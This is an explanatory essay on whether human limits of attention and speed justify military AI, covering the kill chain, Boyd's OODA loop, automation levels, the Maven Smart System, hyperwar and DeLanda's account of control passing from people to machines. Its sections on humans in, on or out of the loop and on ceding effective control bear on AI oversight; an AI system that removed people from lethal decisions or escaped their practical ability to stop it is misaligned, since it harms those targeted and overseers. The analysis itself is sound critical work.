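# Human limits of attention and speed as a reason for using AI in war

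## How a strike is decided and where machines enter

Armed forces cite limits on human attention and speed as reasons for using artificial intelligence (AI) in war. Drones, satellites, radars and intercepted messages supply more material than analysts can examine, which military writers call data overload. Some attacks, such as a missile flying low towards a ship, can also unfold faster than a crew can react. Many officers and officials conclude from these limits that machines should take over part of the work between noticing something and shooting at it. Critics dispute this conclusion, and some also dispute the limits. The argument is hard to follow without knowing what that work involves, who does it, and which parts software already does.

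### The kill chain

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. American forces count six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In an invented example, a truck carrying a ballistic missile leaves a shed at the edge of a town at seven in the evening, and its crew means to fire and be back under cover within the hour. The staff roles and checks below come from the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* and from *JP 3-60* (2018), the US joint forces' targeting manual.

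In the *find* step, a drone is circling an area because planners had marked it as a likely place for launchers. An intelligence analyst watching the video feed notices a long vehicle moving. She has already watched hours of ordinary traffic, and may also have a radar track and an intercepted call. She must judge whether the vehicle deserves a closer look. She can pass it on as a potential target, leave it to the slower planning process, keep watching, or discard it. A discarded object may go onto the no-strike list, which names things that forces must not attack.

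In the *fix* step, staff turn more sensors on the truck to identify it and locate it exactly. They compare its shape, its radio emissions or its response to an electronic friend-or-foe query with what they know of launchers. They also estimate how long the truck will stay vulnerable, which sets the deadline for the remaining steps. Using a second drone means taking it off another task, and the combat operations division, the part of an air headquarters that runs the current day's missions, usually makes that choice.

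In the *track* step, operators keep a sensor on the truck as it drives. If it goes under a motorway bridge and two similar trucks come out, the operators have to fix the original truck again, and perhaps find it again.

In the target step, people decide whether to attack and with what. The combat operations division checks the truck against the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that limit when forces may shoot. Its staff estimate the harm to civilians nearby, pick an aircraft and a bomb, make sure no friendly forces are in the way, and bring the options to whoever has the authority to approve the strike. The Air Force warns that this can be the longest step because it has so many requirements.

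In the *engage* stage, the order goes to the aircrew, who must receive and understand it. Headquarters monitors the attack, and staff keep checking for anything that might change the decision, such as a bus pulling up beside the truck.

In the assess stage, analysts go back to the video to judge whether the bomb hit and what it did. A confirmed miss can justify an immediate second attack, but other recommendations normally wait for a fuller assessment.

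For fixed sites, staff do essentially the same work more slowly, usually 72 to 96 hours ahead. For an unplanned target, they may have only minutes. They save time by running steps in parallel, and a single armed drone can take a target through the whole chain because it both finds the target and carries the weapon. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the timing of one strike. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, a report that was never better than doubtful placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders rerouted a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and it had bombed the site by 3 p.m. Hussein survived. A faster aircraft would have saved little time, since about 48 of the 60 minutes passed before the bomber was rerouted.

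Of the six steps in *JP 3-60*, find, fix, track and assess draw mainly on sensors and intelligence staff, while target and engage draw on labour, forces and decision-making. A program that relieves overloaded analysts therefore works on a different part of the chain from one that speeds up approvals, and evidence that a force needs one does not show that it needs the other. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that its forward headquarters typically lack the people for thorough target planning and rely on units at home. In the American air campaign over Libya in 2011, a targeting centre outside the theatre developed about three quarters of the targets.

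### Boyd's loop and tempo

The belief that moving through such a cycle quickly wins fights comes mainly from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, or OODA. In the truck example, finding, fixing and tracking are mostly observation. Orienting means working out from the sensor data that the truck is a launcher, that it is about to fire, and that the town is close. The approval is the decision, the bomb is the action, and assessment begins the next loop.

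The truck's crew runs its own loop, in which it watches the sky, judges the risk, picks a moment and drives. Tempo is the rate at which a force completes these cycles relative to its opponent. If the crew can come out, fire and hide in forty minutes, a headquarters that needs an hour will always strike too late, however careful its work. The archive site *Colonel John Boyd* gives the usual reading, that whoever cycles faster gains an advantage. Because tempo is relative, a force can also gain by slowing its opponent, for example with decoys that the opponent's analysts must stop to examine.

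Boyd's own version was less tidy. He published almost nothing and spread his ideas through briefings, which Air University Press published long after his death as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, an essay on his associate Chet Richards's site, Slightly East of New, Boyd spoke of operating "inside" an opponent's loop from the mid-1970s but was still describing a simple sequence of four stages as late as 1989. Another essay on the site, *Influence strategies*, reports that the phrase "OODA loop" appears by itself on five of the 319 slides that preceded Boyd's last briefing, and that none of the five defines it.

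Boyd's final diagram of the observe-orient-decide-act loop has most of its detail around orientation, which is shaped by cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience and new information. Orientation also guides action directly, through what Boyd called "implicit guidance and control", so a practised crew can act without a separate decision. Both features complicate the use of Boyd's work to argue for speed. A force that goes through the loop quickly with a poor understanding of the situation hits the wrong target sooner. And if trained people often act without an explicit decision, it is harder to say exactly what a machine removes when it shortens the decision process.

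War colleges and business schools teach Boyd's ideas, according to Marine Corps University's foreword to a recent book on him. Officials still use a short version of those ideas. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, summed up his task as "making better decisions faster" (ExecutiveGov, 2026).

### What a machine can take over

Boyd's loop describes the work but not how much of it a machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a way to describe that by dividing what a machine can do into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate some functions more than others. Three kinds of military system show this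 range. Their levels are approximate because real products differ by version and mode.

| System | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-sorting program | Low: people choose where the drone looks | High: software picks out vehicles and people in the footage | None | None |
| Target recommender | Medium: many feeds flow in without a person fetching them | High: software combines them and flags likely targets | Medium: software ranks targets or options, and a person chooses | None |
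| Ship's automatic gun, in automatic mode | High: radar searches the sky | High: software computes course and speed and rates the threat | High: software picks a track that meets preset criteria | High: the gun aims and fires |

A person using the video sorter still has to conclude that the long vehicle inside the coloured box is a launcher. The recommender supplies that conclusion, but it leaves the person more to judge when it shows ten ranked candidates with their evidence than when it shows one candidate with an approval button. The ship's crew decides earlier, when it sets the criteria and switches the gun to automatic.

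Parasuraman and colleagues propose that designers decide how much to automate each function by considering first the effect on human performance, then the reliability of the automation and the consequences of wrong actions. Their reason is that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, an analyst who used to watch video and now checks a program's alerts has a different job and can make different mistakes.

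The video sorter and the recommender are decision-support systems, software that sorts data or recommends actions while a person gives the order. The gun in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon because, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. This distinction does not depend on how advanced the software is, since an autonomous gun can run on simple rules and a recommender can use the newest machine learning.

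Decision support is older than most of the debate suggests. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates it to the 1970s, when such systems relied on elaborate decision trees. Current ones learn patterns from large bodies of data, and can recognise tanks in live video or sift radio traffic. The paper mainly argues that people should name the kind of system they mean, because an objection to one kind often fails against another. A common worry about decision support, for example, is that the framing of the options sways the person who chooses, or that the person trusts the software too readily. An autonomous weapon has no one to sway at the moment of firing, so the worry is about what it will do in circumstances that its makers and users did not foresee.

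A second set of terms describes the person's role. A person is *in* the loop if each action needs their approval, as when an officer must confirm every target from a recommender. A person is *on* the loop if they watch the system and can stop it. *Out* of the loop means that no one can intervene in time. The role depends on the time available as well as on the system's design. A sailor with a working stop button is on the loop while the gun tracks a slow drone, but out of it if a missile will arrive before the sailor can press the button.

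### The Maven Smart System

Much of the current argument concerns one product, the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project. The US government owns it and the company Palantir develops it. It combines drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and maps in one interface, where users identify targets, weigh possible responses and follow the outcome. In the four-function model, it is strongest in analysis and also supports some of the selection of decisions. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that in May 2024 the Pentagon was paying for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. According to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), senior Pentagon official James Mazol put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and above 100,000 by 22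 September, after the war with Iran had begun. The article also reports a March order to make Maven a formal program of record by the end of the fiscal year. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that every Marine Corps command, including reserves, has had access since 1 October; the earlier licence covered only certain units on a secret network. The user count is a poor guide to how many people choose targets with AI, because Marines also file routine situation reports through Maven and the Pentagon is extending it to supply chains and budget data.

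### Three meanings of control

Defenders of such systems often say that a human remains in control, while critics say that humans have lost control. They often mean different things by "control".

When staff officers talk about who decides a strike, they tend to mean who has the *authority to give the order*. For missions planned in advance, the U.S. Air Force normally gives that authority to the weapon's operator once the joint force commander has approved the mission. For unplanned targets, it prefers to give the authority to the command post that has the best information about the situation and a direct line to the crew. For the truck, the air commander might delegate it to the chief of combat operations. Some sensitive targets need approval from someone above the commander of the whole operation.

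Control can also mean *causal influence on the outcome*. If the analyst had passed over the truck, or a sorting program had never drawn a box around it, the chief would have had nothing to approve. Either could have changed the outcome, though neither has the authority to strike.

The *practical ability to refuse or stop* an attack requires time, enough information to form a doubt, and some means of halting the attack. A chief with forty seconds and a single still image has little of this ability, even though he keeps his full authority. A pilot who sees the bus and doesn't release the bomb has the ability, though she had no part in choosing the target.

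In a single strike, different people and machines can give the order, choose the target and have the chance to stop the attack. For example, an officer may order the strike and software may determine which truck the bomb hits, without anyone having a realistic chance to say no.

The literature offers four competing views of where reliance on machines leads. Supporters of military AI argue that machines are needed because sensors produce more data than people can read, attacks come faster than people can respond, and a force that refuses AI will lose to one that uses it. The philosopher Manuel DeLanda and others hold that control over the process passes step by step from the human body to hardware, then to software, then to data, even where a person still signs the order. Defenders of human command argue that people stay in charge because commanders decide beforehand what a machine may attack,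 where and for how long. A fourth group holds that armed forces create the overload and haste themselves, by buying more sensors and demanding more targets at a faster pace, and then present machines as the solution.

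## The case that machines are needed because people cannot keep up

Supporters of military AI often conflate two arguments, one about the volume of data and one about tempo. These rest on different facts and support building different kinds of machines, so a reader can accept one and reject the other.

### The volume argument

In its strongest form, the volume argument has four premises and a conclusion:

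1. Sensors produce more material than analysts can examine, and the material grows faster than the number of analysts.
2. Some of the material that nobody examines would have saved lives or changed the result of a battle.
3. Armed forces cannot close the gap by hiring and training more analysts.
4. Analysts who use sorting software find more of what matters than the same analysts would without it.
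5. Armed forces should therefore hand part of the sorting to software.

This conclusion is modest, and someone who opposes autonomous weapons could accept the whole argument. The analyst watching the edge of the town would get an alert when a long vehicle moved, and the people after her in the kill chain would work as before.

The problem is much older than drones. In the early 1950s American air defence still relied largely on radar operators telephoning aircraft positions to a control centre, where plotters marked them by hand on a large board. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949 the US Air Force feared a mass bomber raid, which would have produced positions faster than anyone could plot them. It responded by building SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network of computer centres that began operating in 1958. The computers received radar data over telephone lines, merged the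 reports into tracks and displayed them on screens, where operators used a light gun to select a track and see its details. Officers decided which tracks to treat as hostile and which interceptors to send. The computer then calculated a course to the bomber and could transmit it to the fighter's autopilot.

SAGE did the plotting and the arithmetic, while people still decided whether to attack. This is roughly the division of labour that people who make the volume argument recommend. No raid ever tested SAGE, so it provides little evidence of how well that division works. By the time the network was complete, in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union was also turning to ballistic missiles, which SAGE could not stop.

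Almost six decades after SAGE began operating, the Pentagon had too much video for people to watch. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, then its second-ranking official, founded Project Maven with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work wanted to turn "the enormous volume of data available to DoD into actionable intelligence" and to do so "at speed". He gave the team the narrow first task of automating or assisting the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS). The team had to organise the labelling of data, build or buy algorithms, find the computing power to run them, and fit the results into existing programmes in 90-day stages. The first algorithms would detect and classify objects and raise alerts. Work expected them to reduce the "human factors burden" of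 watching video, yield more usable intelligence and improve decisions. He did not ask for software that recommends or approves strikes.

Work gave no figures for the backlog and cited "numerous studies" on the need for AI without naming one. An official Department of Defense article from that year described a workforce "increasingly overwhelmed by incoming data", including millions of hours of video, and said the project's immediate focus was 38 classes of objects. Breaking Defense's *DSD Work Unleashes AI on Intel Data* (2017) also reported that imagery analysts could not keep up. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the project, discussed the alternative of hiring more people in a talk covered in Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017). The magazine wrote that adding 1,000 more intelligence analysts was "neither realistic nor feasible".

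These accounts make it credible that there was more footage than analysts could watch, even though they come mostly from officials who wanted the project. They give much weaker support to the premise that the unwatched footage mattered, since a million hours of video may show mostly empty road. To find out what was missed, someone would have to sample the unwatched footage and count the things an analyst would have acted on. The early evidence that the software helped was also thin. An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that a team of six had grown into a project with tools already in use against ISIS, and that military intelligence users praised them strongly. That praise is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many launchers the users found or missed.

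The war in Ukraine has increased the amount of data. According to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, and they collect many terabytes of footage every day. If each of 9,000 drones recorded for only 20 minutes, 375 people would need a full eight-hour shift to watch the resulting 3,000 hours of video once. Acoustic sensors and electronic-warfare equipment add more data. The video total overstates the backlog, because the pilots of small attack drones already watch their feeds in order to fly. But a pilot steering towards one vehicle may not notice another at the edge of the frame, and he can't compare his video with what a drone ten kilometres away recorded last week. Ukraine is also opening its data to allied developers who train AI on it, so footage that nobody had time to watch during a battle can still be valuable afterwards.

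### The tempo argument

The tempo argument leads to a stronger conclusion:

1. Between otherwise similar forces, the one that observes, decides and acts faster usually wins.
2. Machines can complete much of this cycle far faster than people can.
3. A person who must approve each action limits how fast the whole cycle can run.
4. A capable opponent will remove that limit from its own forces.
5. A force that keeps the limit will therefore lose to that opponent, so it must automate too.

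Suppose a headquarters needs an hour to strike the missile truck, with 45 minutes for finding, fixing and tracking it and 15 for approval. If software cuts the 45 minutes to five, the total falls to 20 minutes, and approval goes from a quarter of the time to three quarters. The approving officer is now the slowest part of the process, despite working as fast as before. Using software to handle the volume of work can therefore create pressure to make decisions faster.

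The argument holds only when the opponent acts faster than people can decide. In the same example, the truck's crew, with its 40-minute cycle, already loses to a headquarters that needs 20 minutes. Removing the officer from the decision would help only against a crew with a cycle shorter than 20 minutes. How much time a force has for human judgement depends on the opponent's actual speed, which is very different for a truck and for a missile approaching a ship.

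Work himself moved from one argument to the other. In 2017 he wanted help for analysts. Two years later, after leaving office, he asked about war at machine speed, "at what point is the human an impediment?" Hot Air's *Coming soon to a battlefield* (2019), which includes his question, also described a very fast recognition system that identified objects correctly only 58 percent of the time. Recognition software has improved a great deal since then, but the example still shows a gap in the argument. The premise that faster forces win holds only if their decisions stay roughly as good.

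### Hyperwar

John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, made the most ambitious version of the tempo argument in their 2017 article "On Hyperwar". The article, which the think tank American Security Project quotes, uses "hyperwar" for wars in which human decisions are "almost entirely absent" from Boyd's loop. People would set broad aims, and machines would plan, act and adapt. In an interview for C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain said the cycle would become so tight that it would be "almost impossible to keep humans in the loop in most places".

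In their later book *Hyperwar*, Husain and Allen explain that a small force can beat a larger one if it concentrates where the enemy cannot reinforce in time. This takes many decisions about where to strike, how to approach, which targets to hit and how to avoid return fire. Human staffs make these decisions slowly and tire as they go. Software could coordinate a large group of sensors and weapons at once, mass them for an attack and disperse them before the enemy responded. Because software costs little to copy, Husain and Allen expect an almost unlimited supply of such decisions. Part of the advantage comes from coordination, since a hundred drones that arrive together can overwhelm a defence that would have shot them down if they had arrived one by one.

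Jamming is a reason for autonomy that doesn't depend on human slowness. It can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and a pilot who can't see the drone's video can't respond, however fast they are. According to an analysis published by PubAffairs Bruxelles, most front-line AI in Ukraine does narrow jobs such as steering a drone in its final approach or tracking a target, especially where electronic warfare disrupts communications. Operators keep control over lethal decisions. The same analysis describes AI's main value as the "compression of the decision cycle", because commanders receive filtered information instead of raw feeds.

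Can Kasapoglu applies the word "hyperwar" to the war in Ukraine, but in *Ukraine's Drone War* describes battle networks that join robotic weapons, sensors and software with human command. A war in which people still make the lethal decisions is not hyperwar under the 2017 definition. So far, the evidence from Ukraine supports the more limited claim that forces fight better when software shortens the work around a human decision.

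A 2025 exercise in Estonia gave supporters a more dramatic result. According to RBC-Ukraine's *NATO not ready for drone war* (2026), an opposing unit of about 100 people "eliminated" two battalions in a day of simulated fighting, using more than 30 drones over an area of less than ten square kilometres. The problems included slow decision-making, poor camouflage and outdated tactics, so the exercise cannot show how many of the losses faster decisions alone would have prevented.

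### The battlefield singularity

Elsa Kania, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, surveyed Chinese-language articles, plans and patents in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). She reported that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, also expected a battlefield "singularity", the point at which, in her words, "human cognition can no longer keep pace with the speed of decision-making" and the tempo of combat. Commanders would keep ultimate authority but would no longer take part in each decision, moving from in the loop to on the loop.

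Kania is more cautious than the American writers who often treat this as evidence of what China will do. She found no official PLA strategy for AI and thought a consensus on removing people unlikely. PLA leaders also tend to centralise command and distrust subordinates. They could therefore see machines as a way around unreliable junior officers, or they could be unwilling to give a machine powers that they withhold from a colonel.

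She also traced much of the PLA's interest to the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The PLA held high-level seminars on the result. The match showed that a machine could make better decisions than an expert under fixed rules, but it offered very little evidence about what happens when one side in a war acts twice as often as the other. Go players take turns, so a faster player gets no extra moves, and both players see the whole board.

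Another difficulty is the premise that a capable opponent will automate. Kania found that PLA researchers closely tracked American programmes and feared falling a generation behind. They studied Deep Green, for example, a Pentagon research project of the 2000s meant to help commanders predict the results of their choices and stay ahead of an enemy's decisions. American officials, in turn, justify their own programmes by the risk that rivals will get ahead. Each side can therefore support the premise with documents that the other wrote partly in response to its rival. The danger may still be real, since two states that fear each other's automation may both build it, but essays about the future are weak evidence of what either has fielded.

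### The American strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, signed an AI strategy for the department. He called military AI a race and concluded that "speed wins". He also told his department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means how far an AI system does what its makers and users intend, and he did not estimate either risk.

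Hegseth's orders for speed are mostly about adopting technology faster. He wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, monthly progress reports, and a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Emil Michael, his under secretary for research, said in a press release reported by ExecutiveGov that the department would match the pace of the American AI industry. Only some of the projects concern decisions in combat. One of these, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

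A force that updates its software faster than an enemy can adapt gains a kind of tempo, but that is different from showing that people are too slow to approve strikes. A headquarters could install a new model every month and still keep a person in charge of every attack. The haste also weakens the rest of the case. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles, but a force would need tests to learn whether its software sorts video or picks targets well enough to justify using it.

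The volume argument appears in the strategy too, but by 2026 the data that had burdened analysts in 2017 had also become a resource for building the machines. Hegseth treats two decades of operational data as an American advantage that no other military can copy, and orders officials to justify within seven days any refusal to share data with his chief AI office.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, accepts the advantage of speed but ranks the risks differently from Hegseth. In CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he called the competitive benefits of letting machines run the battlefield clear, but warned that the effects of people "ceding effective control" could be catastrophic. If he is right, a force could be defeated for moving too slowly but could also do itself great damage by moving quickly, and "automate or lose" accounts only for the first risk.

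### The moral version

Supporters also argue that AI could save people who would otherwise be killed by mistake. An analyst in the eleventh hour of a shift may miss a bus that pulls up beside a targeted truck. If software would have flagged the bus, they argue, a commander who refuses to use it accepts preventable deaths. This argument requires only that fewer people die when the software is used than when tired staff work alone.

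Husain and Allen write, "Tired brains cannot carefully deliberate". They cite research on judges, which they credit to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, as showing that low glucose can cause wrong rulings. This overstates the research. Kahneman popularised it, but Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011) conducted the study, which examined parole decisions in Israel. They found that favourable rulings fell from about 65 percent to almost none over a session and recovered after a break for food. They did not measure glucose or check which rulings were correct, and critics pointed out that prisoners without lawyers, who fare worse, tended to come last in a session. Other work has firmly established that tired people make more mistakes, but the parole study is weak evidence for it.

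Husain also made a moral argument in the C4ISRNET interview. Soldiers follow procedures that protect their own lives, so they may shoot at an approaching car before they know who is in it. Because a machine has no life to protect, its makers could program it to wait, accept its own destruction and fire only when it is more certain. Husain imagined a swarm that confirms the identity of one commander and kills only him with a small charge. This argument depends on commanders choosing to set their machines that cautiously and accepting the losses, not on anyone being tired or slow.

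In the fatigue argument, the realistic comparison is between a tired analyst with software and a tired analyst without it. The analyst with software may make new mistakes by trusting it too much. A handbook from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-accredited body, lists this automation bias among the risks of military AI and reduced workload among the expected benefits. Shorter shifts would also help. The number of strikes matters too. If a force makes 100 strikes and 10 percent hit the wrong people, it makes 10 fatal errors. If software halves the error rate but lets the force make 300 strikes, it makes 15. The moral case is strongest where a force uses machines to check strikes it would have made anyway.

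### What supporters concede about human authority

Few supporters propose letting machines decide whether to go to war. Husain reserved that choice for people and said that a person might still be needed to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflicts. He warned that a force that gave up too much human control too soon would risk "compromising transparency and safety", but that one that kept too much would suffer "at the hands of tight enemy OODA loops".

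Centres that advise NATO but do not set its policy concede more to the need for human judgement. *Advancing Human–Machine Teaming* (2025), which JAPCC wrote with the alliance's centre for command and control (C2COE), treats the accelerating pace of war as a reason to combine machines with human judgement. C2COE's own *Human Oversight in AI* (2025) goes further and asks armed forces to weigh each step towards automation against their ethical duties and the importance of human judgement in war.

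Hegseth's strategy has no passage on who must approve the use of force. The omission does not repeal rules elsewhere, but he also told officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with his memo. He told them to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services as well, which would prevent suppliers from imposing limits stricter than the law.

These concessions protect some kinds of control better than others. Under the volume argument, the officer keeps the authority to order a strike and the time to refuse it, while the software gains influence over what he sees. In hyperwar, a commander keeps authority over the aims of the campaign but loses any practical chance to stop a particular attack. The commander who Husain says will continue to "supply intent" has much less power than the chief of combat operations who approves the strike on the truck.

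### Which premises are open to test

Most of the premises are factual claims that evidence could overturn. Armed forces can count how much footage goes unwatched and check a sample for what they missed. They can give the same footage to analysts with and without software and compare their finds and false alarms. They can also test whether analysts are the real constraint. By one account, a 20-person American targeting team using Maven matched the output of some 2,000 people working in 2003, which would support the volume argument if the two groups did comparable work.

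A fair test of whether faster decisions help a force win would hold the weapons and information constant and vary only how quickly each side decides. It would record attacks on the wrong targets as well as victories, because a force can speed up by checking less. Researchers would also need to time each step of real operations, since cutting a minute from an approval achieves little if an aircraft needs half an hour to arrive. The claim that opponents will remove people from their decisions is harder to check, because states hide their best systems. Equipment in service and orders to troops would be better evidence than speculative articles.

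Hegseth's judgement that delay is more dangerous than imperfect alignment is partly a forecast, which better data could correct. It is also a choice about how many mistaken deaths a state should accept in exchange for a better chance of winning. No experiment can settle that choice, and even with better data, someone would have to answer for it.

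## The case that control passes from people to machines

The philosopher Manuel DeLanda argues that decisions to adopt military machines accumulate, whereas supporters of military AI usually treat each one as a separate choice that a commander makes for a reason and could later reverse. His book *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991) traces how armies moved knowledge and decisions from individual soldiers into drill, machinery and eventually computers over several centuries. Other writers reach a similar conclusion starting from the slowness of the human mind. The starting point matters because a force that centralises too much needs a different remedy from one whose people are too slow.

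### How armies removed individual judgement

DeLanda tells part of his story through an invented narrator, a robot historian of the future who studies the ancestry of its own kind. It would care about the clocks, engines and calculating devices from which robots descend, have little interest in famous generals, and see people mainly as the builders of machines. Techgnosis' *war in the age of intelligent machines*, a 1992 review, quotes the book's comparison of humans to "industrious insects" that pollinate a species of machine. The narrator helps readers notice how much of an army's knowledge is built into its equipment and routines. But a historian who knows that the story ends in robots will tend to pick the inventions that lead there, so this way of telling the story can't show that the ending was ever likely.

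DeLanda's cases are more convincing. Frederick the Great's officers drilled Prussian infantry until the men loaded, fired and turned on command without thinking, so that one person could make all the decisions for a whole line of musketeers. In the nineteenth century, American arsenals replaced craftsmen's judgment with gauges and fixed sequences of work to make muskets with interchangeable parts. During the Cold War, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the US Air Force, found that people in war games were reluctant to start a nuclear exchange. DeLanda says this was one reason for writing programs that could play both sides.

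The Prussian officers wanted obedience, the people running the arsenals wanted identical parts, and the analysts wanted a game that went on after human players would have stopped. None of them had too much to read or too little time to react.

The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the word friction for the accidents, delays and misunderstandings that make simple things hard in war. A headquarters can respond to friction by demanding more reports and making more of the decisions itself. DeLanda, drawing on the historian Martin van Creveld, thought this tends to backfire. Every unit has to send reports up and wait for orders, so the headquarters gains certainty at the units' expense, and it soon has more messages than it can read. The alternative is to let the people who meet a surprise deal with it. A German commander in 1940, for example, could tell a subordinate which bridge to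 take and leave him to work out how.

### Machines that choose their own targets

By the 1980s the Pentagon was funding expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from specialists. Companies were also building prototypes such as the Prowler, a small armed vehicle meant to patrol on its own and tell friend from enemy. DeLanda feared that such machines would move from advising people to executing decisions. He used the term "predatory machine" for a weapon that finds and attacks its own targets. An advisory program would rank the missile truck first on a list, while a predatory machine would search for trucks and destroy them.

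*war and machines*, an essay by a critic of DeLanda's book, quotes his claim that the military has "the will to endow machines with predatory capabilities". The critic accepts that robot weapons may come and welcomes them, because people have always looked for weapons that let them fight at less risk to themselves. DeLanda's history can easily miss this motive. For example, armies buy bomb-disposal robots because a robot can be blown up in a technician's place, even though it works more slowly and gives generals no extra authority.

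The term "predatory machine" is also imprecise. From 1980 the US Navy had automatic guns in service that could select and fire at incoming missiles, so taken literally, the term covers weapons that ships carried a decade before DeLanda wrote. He seems to have meant machines that hunt for targets, whereas these guns fire at what approaches the ship.

He thought outcomes other than the predatory machine were possible. The book ends with the interface, the screens and controls through which people and computers act on each other. Designers can use it to shut people out, so that the machine only delivers results. They can also follow researchers such as J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart, who promoted computers that a person could question and redirect while working. That research began in the 1960s and was partly funded by the Pentagon.

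The same target-recommendation algorithm could have two different interfaces. One shows the analyst a box around a truck and a button marked "approve", so she can catch only the mistakes that are visible in the picture. The other lets her ask why the truck scored highly, check whether the score holds without an intercepted phone call, and look at the five vehicles ranked below it. She can then also find out if the recommendation depends entirely on that one doubtful call.

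### The migration of control

DeLanda's "Meshworks, Hierarchies and Interfaces" describes more exactly how control passes from people to machines. The essay appeared in a 1998 collection on architecture and virtual space, according to Tyler's *Manuel Delanda Annotated Bibliography*. It is about software agents, programs that carry out tasks for a computer user with some independence. In the essay, control lies with whatever determines the next operation in a process. DeLanda traces control from the human body to hardware, then to software, to data, and finally to the world outside the machine. The steps below extend his scheme to weapons.

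DeLanda's example of control moving from body to hardware is the Jacquard loom of the early 1800s. Weaving a pattern requires lifting the right threads before each pass of the shuttle. On earlier looms an assistant did this by hand, while Jacquard's loom lifted them according to holes in a chain of cards. DeLanda stresses that the cards held only the pattern, which is data. They contained no instruction to skip a card or read it differently, so control lay in the mechanism that read them. A modern equivalent is the motorised mount that keeps a drone's camera on a truck once an operator has locked on to it, making the small corrections she would otherwise make by hand.

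Historians of weaving dispute how much the loom changed. *weaving as binary art* points out that Jacquard added a device for feeding in data, and that weavers can make any fabric without it. It also quotes the theorist Sadie Plant, who in 1995 described the same loom in almost the same phrase as DeLanda but treated the cards as its software. The objection bears on targeting because the loom took over the selection of threads while a designer still chose the pattern. Likewise, the camera mount takes over the steering, but the operator still chooses the vehicle.

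Control moved from hardware to software with the work of the mathematician Alan Turing. In 1936 he imagined a machine with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a fixed table of rules. At first the control is in the head, but Turing saw that the table itself could be written on the tape, so that one machine could do the work of any other. DeLanda thinks the move was complete once programmers used subroutines, small programs that a master program calls as needed and that return control when they finish. DeLanda dates Turing's idea of the subroutine to the 1950s, although Turing had already described it in a computer design of 1945. In a target recommender built this way, a master program calls separate routines to detect vehicles, track them, compare them with the no-strike list and rank them. A developer can change the order or the criteria without modifying the drone.

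A master program can respond only to situations that its programmers foresaw, so some people trying to build robots wrote small programs that watch a shared store of data instead. Each one acts when a particular pattern appears, without a master program calling it. DeLanda concludes that the data now control the process. In a recommender of this kind, an intercepted call near the shed might prompt one program to link the caller to the truck. The link would raise the truck's score, and the higher score would prompt another program to request a new image, though nobody had planned that sequence for that truck.

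Machine learning gives data a further role that DeLanda's steps leave out. New data trigger the process, but the data used in training have already shaped how the software will respond. Developers train it on thousands of images that people have labelled, and those labels largely determine what it will classify as a launcher. If most of the launchers in those images stand in open desert, the software may do badly at the edge of a town.

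The final step is to have sensors feed the store of data directly. When the truck leaves its shed, the sensors register it and the programs respond, so events outside the machine now drive the computation. DeLanda saw this as an advantage for a robot, which could react to surroundings its makers had not predicted. But in war the surroundings include an enemy, whose crew can park a dummy launcher in a field and set off the same chain of programs that a real launcher would. The crew thereby gains some control, in DeLanda's sense, over what the American headquarters sees next.

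In the book, armies use machines to gather decisions at the top, while in the essay control disperses from a master program to many small ones. Both can happen in one system. A recommender's program can be highly decentralised and still deliver its results to a single headquarters that decides everything. DeLanda warned against sorting the world neatly into hierarchies and meshworks, his word for decentralised networks of unlike parts, and wrote that the contrast "should be understood in purely relative terms" (reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Hierarchies and Meshworks Are Always Mixed*).

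### Control of a program and authority over force

In DeLanda's steps, "control" means what it does to a programmer, which is determining what instruction runs next. Moving that control into software or data does not by itself transfer the authority to order an attack. The chief of combat operations can still reject the truck, order a higher alert threshold, or have the recommender switched off.

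The steps establish a change in causal influence, as when the programs rank the truck eleventh and the officer sees only the first ten targets. To conclude that he has lost control, DeLanda's readers must also assume that he lacks the time, the information or the will to depart from what the software shows him. The essay gives no evidence for this assumption. Whether it is true depends on how people behave when using such systems, including how far they suffer from automation bias.

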